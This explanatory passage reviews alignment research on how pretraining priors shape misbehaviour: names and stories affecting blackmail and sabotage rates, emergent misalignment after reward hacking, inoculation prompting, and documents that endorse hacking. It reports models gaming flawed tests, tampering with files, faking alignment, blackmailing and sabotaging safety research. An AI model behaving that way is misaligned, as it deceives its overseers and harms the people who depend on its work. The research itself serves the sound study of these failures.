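In a scenario where the model could sabotage medical research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had shaped the character called Claude and that other names partly detached the model from it. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the character offered only limited protection. A designer who gave a household robot a friendly new name might weaken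 its safety training in the same way, even if the scalar costs stayed the same.

If expectations about AI cause some of the harm, better expectations should reduce it. To test this, the team generated plainly fictional stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution. None targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. The team then trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained on the transcripts alone.

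A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Neither the stories nor the documents contained a rule against the act being tested. This is good evidence for relying on pretrained concepts, since a broad change in expectations reduced a specific harm. But critics can point out that the model that blackmailed in 65% of cases was relying on a prior that nobody had corrected.

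It is not clear which feature of the stories helped. About 12,000 of them portrayed what the researchers call good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues note that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

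The models learned the facts less well when the team turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents and mostly learn how to behave from chats. A model trained on unfamiliar answers in a chat may instead learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about its values.

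### How a model interprets a reward

Pretraining can also change what a model learns from a reward. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and it then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found later that year that reward hacking could have the same effect. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes, so a model could pass without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models that learned to exploit the loopholes also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, although the training had rewarded them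 only for passing the tests.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that conscientious programmers exploit a loophole 1% of the time and unscrupulous ones 80% of the time. An employer who believes that 10% of programmers are unscrupulous then catches one exploiting a loophole. The probability that this programmer is unscrupulous is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90$$

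The employer should also expect this person to be dishonest in other ways. But if she had asked everyone to look for loopholes, and both kinds of programmer would have done so 80% of the time, the act would not be evidence about character, and the probability would stay at 10%.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded act, without carrying out this calculation. In a pretrained network, that may include a general association between cheating and dishonesty. The small networks in Safety Gym could also learn to exploit a flaw in their rewards, but they had no such association to strengthen because they hadn't been trained on text about cheating.

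Inoculation prompting relies on the same reasoning. During training, the developer tells the model in the prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still exploits the loopholes and earns the reward, but the behaviour no longer implies bad character. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way continued to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in their own programming environment. After inoculation, their models' misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

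The models learned different things from the same reward depending on whether the extra sentence was included, so this result bears on what a scalar signal conveys.

### The evidence against inoculation

Not every replication has found a benefit. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' work with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Most models learned to hack, but they became broadly misaligned only in some runs, and much of the increase in misalignment came from one or two tests. They then trained a small Olmo model six times with different instructions, some forbidding hacking and others permitting or requesting it. Permitting hacking gave no measurable protection against misalignment, and the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of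 misalignment.

That is the opposite of what inoculation should do, but the evidence is weak. Golechha and colleagues trained only one model per prompt and penalized straying from the original model. Their later runs suggested that misalignment would be more common without this penalty. If there was little misalignment to begin with, a prompt could not prevent much. A reply to their post agrees that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

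Even when inoculation works, it may hide a fault instead of removing it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, note that the training prompt is ordinary English, so a user can type it and bring the behaviour back. They used a recent version of the method to train models on examples of bad advice, and when someone typed the training prompt, 12% to 32% of the answers in the informative comparisons were misaligned. When they replaced the English prompt with an invented word that users can't type, this fell to 8% or less, although the new method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

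Africa and Holmes also cite research suggesting that models respond only partly to what a prompt means. Meaningless prompts tend to give little protection, which suggests that meaning matters. But a sentence that resembles the training prompt can trigger the bad behaviour even if it means the opposite. Other researchers attribute part of the effect to the mere presence of a fixed prompt in training. The model may therefore learn both that hacking is acceptable in this setting and that certain words go with bad behaviour.

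According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic nevertheless used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 finding that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A developer who can close a reward loophole should still do so, because inoculation leaves the model practised at exploiting it.

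### Adding an association and overriding one

An inoculation prompt works only while the developer controls the training prompt. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could instead learn the reassuring interpretation beforehand and keep it through later training. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary pretraining text.

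The model seemed to accept the idea. When asked directly, it described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, and it applied the same view to related tasks. It kept that view in debates and under instructions designed to undermine it. It also judged examples of its own hacking more favourably.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which gave it a strong incentive to cheat. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures from a broad automated audit and two scenarios in which the model could benefit by acting against people or their oversight.

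| Preparation for the same task | Learned to hack | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Permission in the training prompt | Yes | Close to models that never hacked |
| Documents approving of hacking | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The model that had learned to approve of hacking became more misaligned than the one with no preparation. The ranges in the table, which cover five runs without the documents and four with them, don't overlap. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest in the group of four, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

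The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, but that probably doesn't account for the difference. By the end, models in both groups were hacking almost all the time, and misalignment stopped rising once they reached that point. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and misalignment, even though every document argued that the two were compatible. The model had already become somewhat more misaligned on one scenario before it learned to hack, but the gap remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

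To test whether documents could steer later learning at all, the researchers used a link that the model did not already have. They generated about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, the model relied on consequences significantly more often than the original model. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone.

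Jose and Stastny conclude that documents of this kind can add an association but do not easily override one that pretraining established. Li and colleagues' model spec midtraining fits this pattern, since pretraining gives a model little basis for linking cheese preferences to views of America.

For the household robot, this would make some lessons much easier to teach than others. A family could probably teach it that blue tape marks things it mustn't touch, because few texts give blue tape any other meaning. Teaching it that a particular kitchen knife is a harmless stage prop would be harder, because that conflicts with almost everything the model has read about knives. That resistance is welcome when the prior is right but a serious problem when it is wrong. The robot's statements may not reveal the problem, since Jose and Stastny's model endorsed the new idea in conversation while learning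 as though the old one were still true.

The distinction is a simplification, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. Their documents also added a link between hacking and helpfulness, and nobody has measured how strong the old link was. They studied one model in one environment and adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They used 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, so a developer with far more documents might succeed. Their most secure finding is that a model's agreement with an idea doesn't establish that the idea will guide what it learns next.

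### Whether the change survives further training

A prior is useful only if it survives later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. Since most of a model's data and computation go into pretraining, tendencies that form there may be hard to overwrite. The paper argues for changing the pretraining text, including its stories and arguments about AI. Models trained on the paper's documents about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned answer on related questions about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

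OpenAI ran its own experiment using the same project's documents about good and bad AIs. The gap on the same questions was smaller, and in chats and agent tasks, later reasoning training affected the results more than the documents did. Training on either set, even the one about badly behaved AIs, left the model at least as well behaved in chats as training on neither. This may be because the documents' subject mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. Training on either set could make misalignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more readily.

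Kutasov and colleagues found more lasting benefits. They trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave all the versions reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning consisted of exercises in avoiding harm, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only success in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Good expectations may last when later training supports them and fade when it rewards only results, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle this.

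A model can pick up a lasting bad habit from a small share of bad examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) created arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or pass by tampering with the files. When they trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. For the models that had not cheated, they then added an earlier stage of training on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the tests, as is common practice.

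The models still hardly cheated at first. During reinforcement learning, several began cheating within 100 steps, and two eventually cheated in more than 96% of cases. The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never began cheating, so the effect depends on the model. The bad examples came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, but they illustrate the danger of unvetted text. Fewer than 200 were enough, and a test just before reinforcement learning would have found almost no cheating.

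Developers could also rely less on the prior and train good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and these persisted when people tried to undermine them. This weakens the claim that good general behaviour has to come from pretraining. It doesn't show that a model could do without pretraining, because rewarding considerate advice can only strengthen consideration in a model that already has some idea of what people need.
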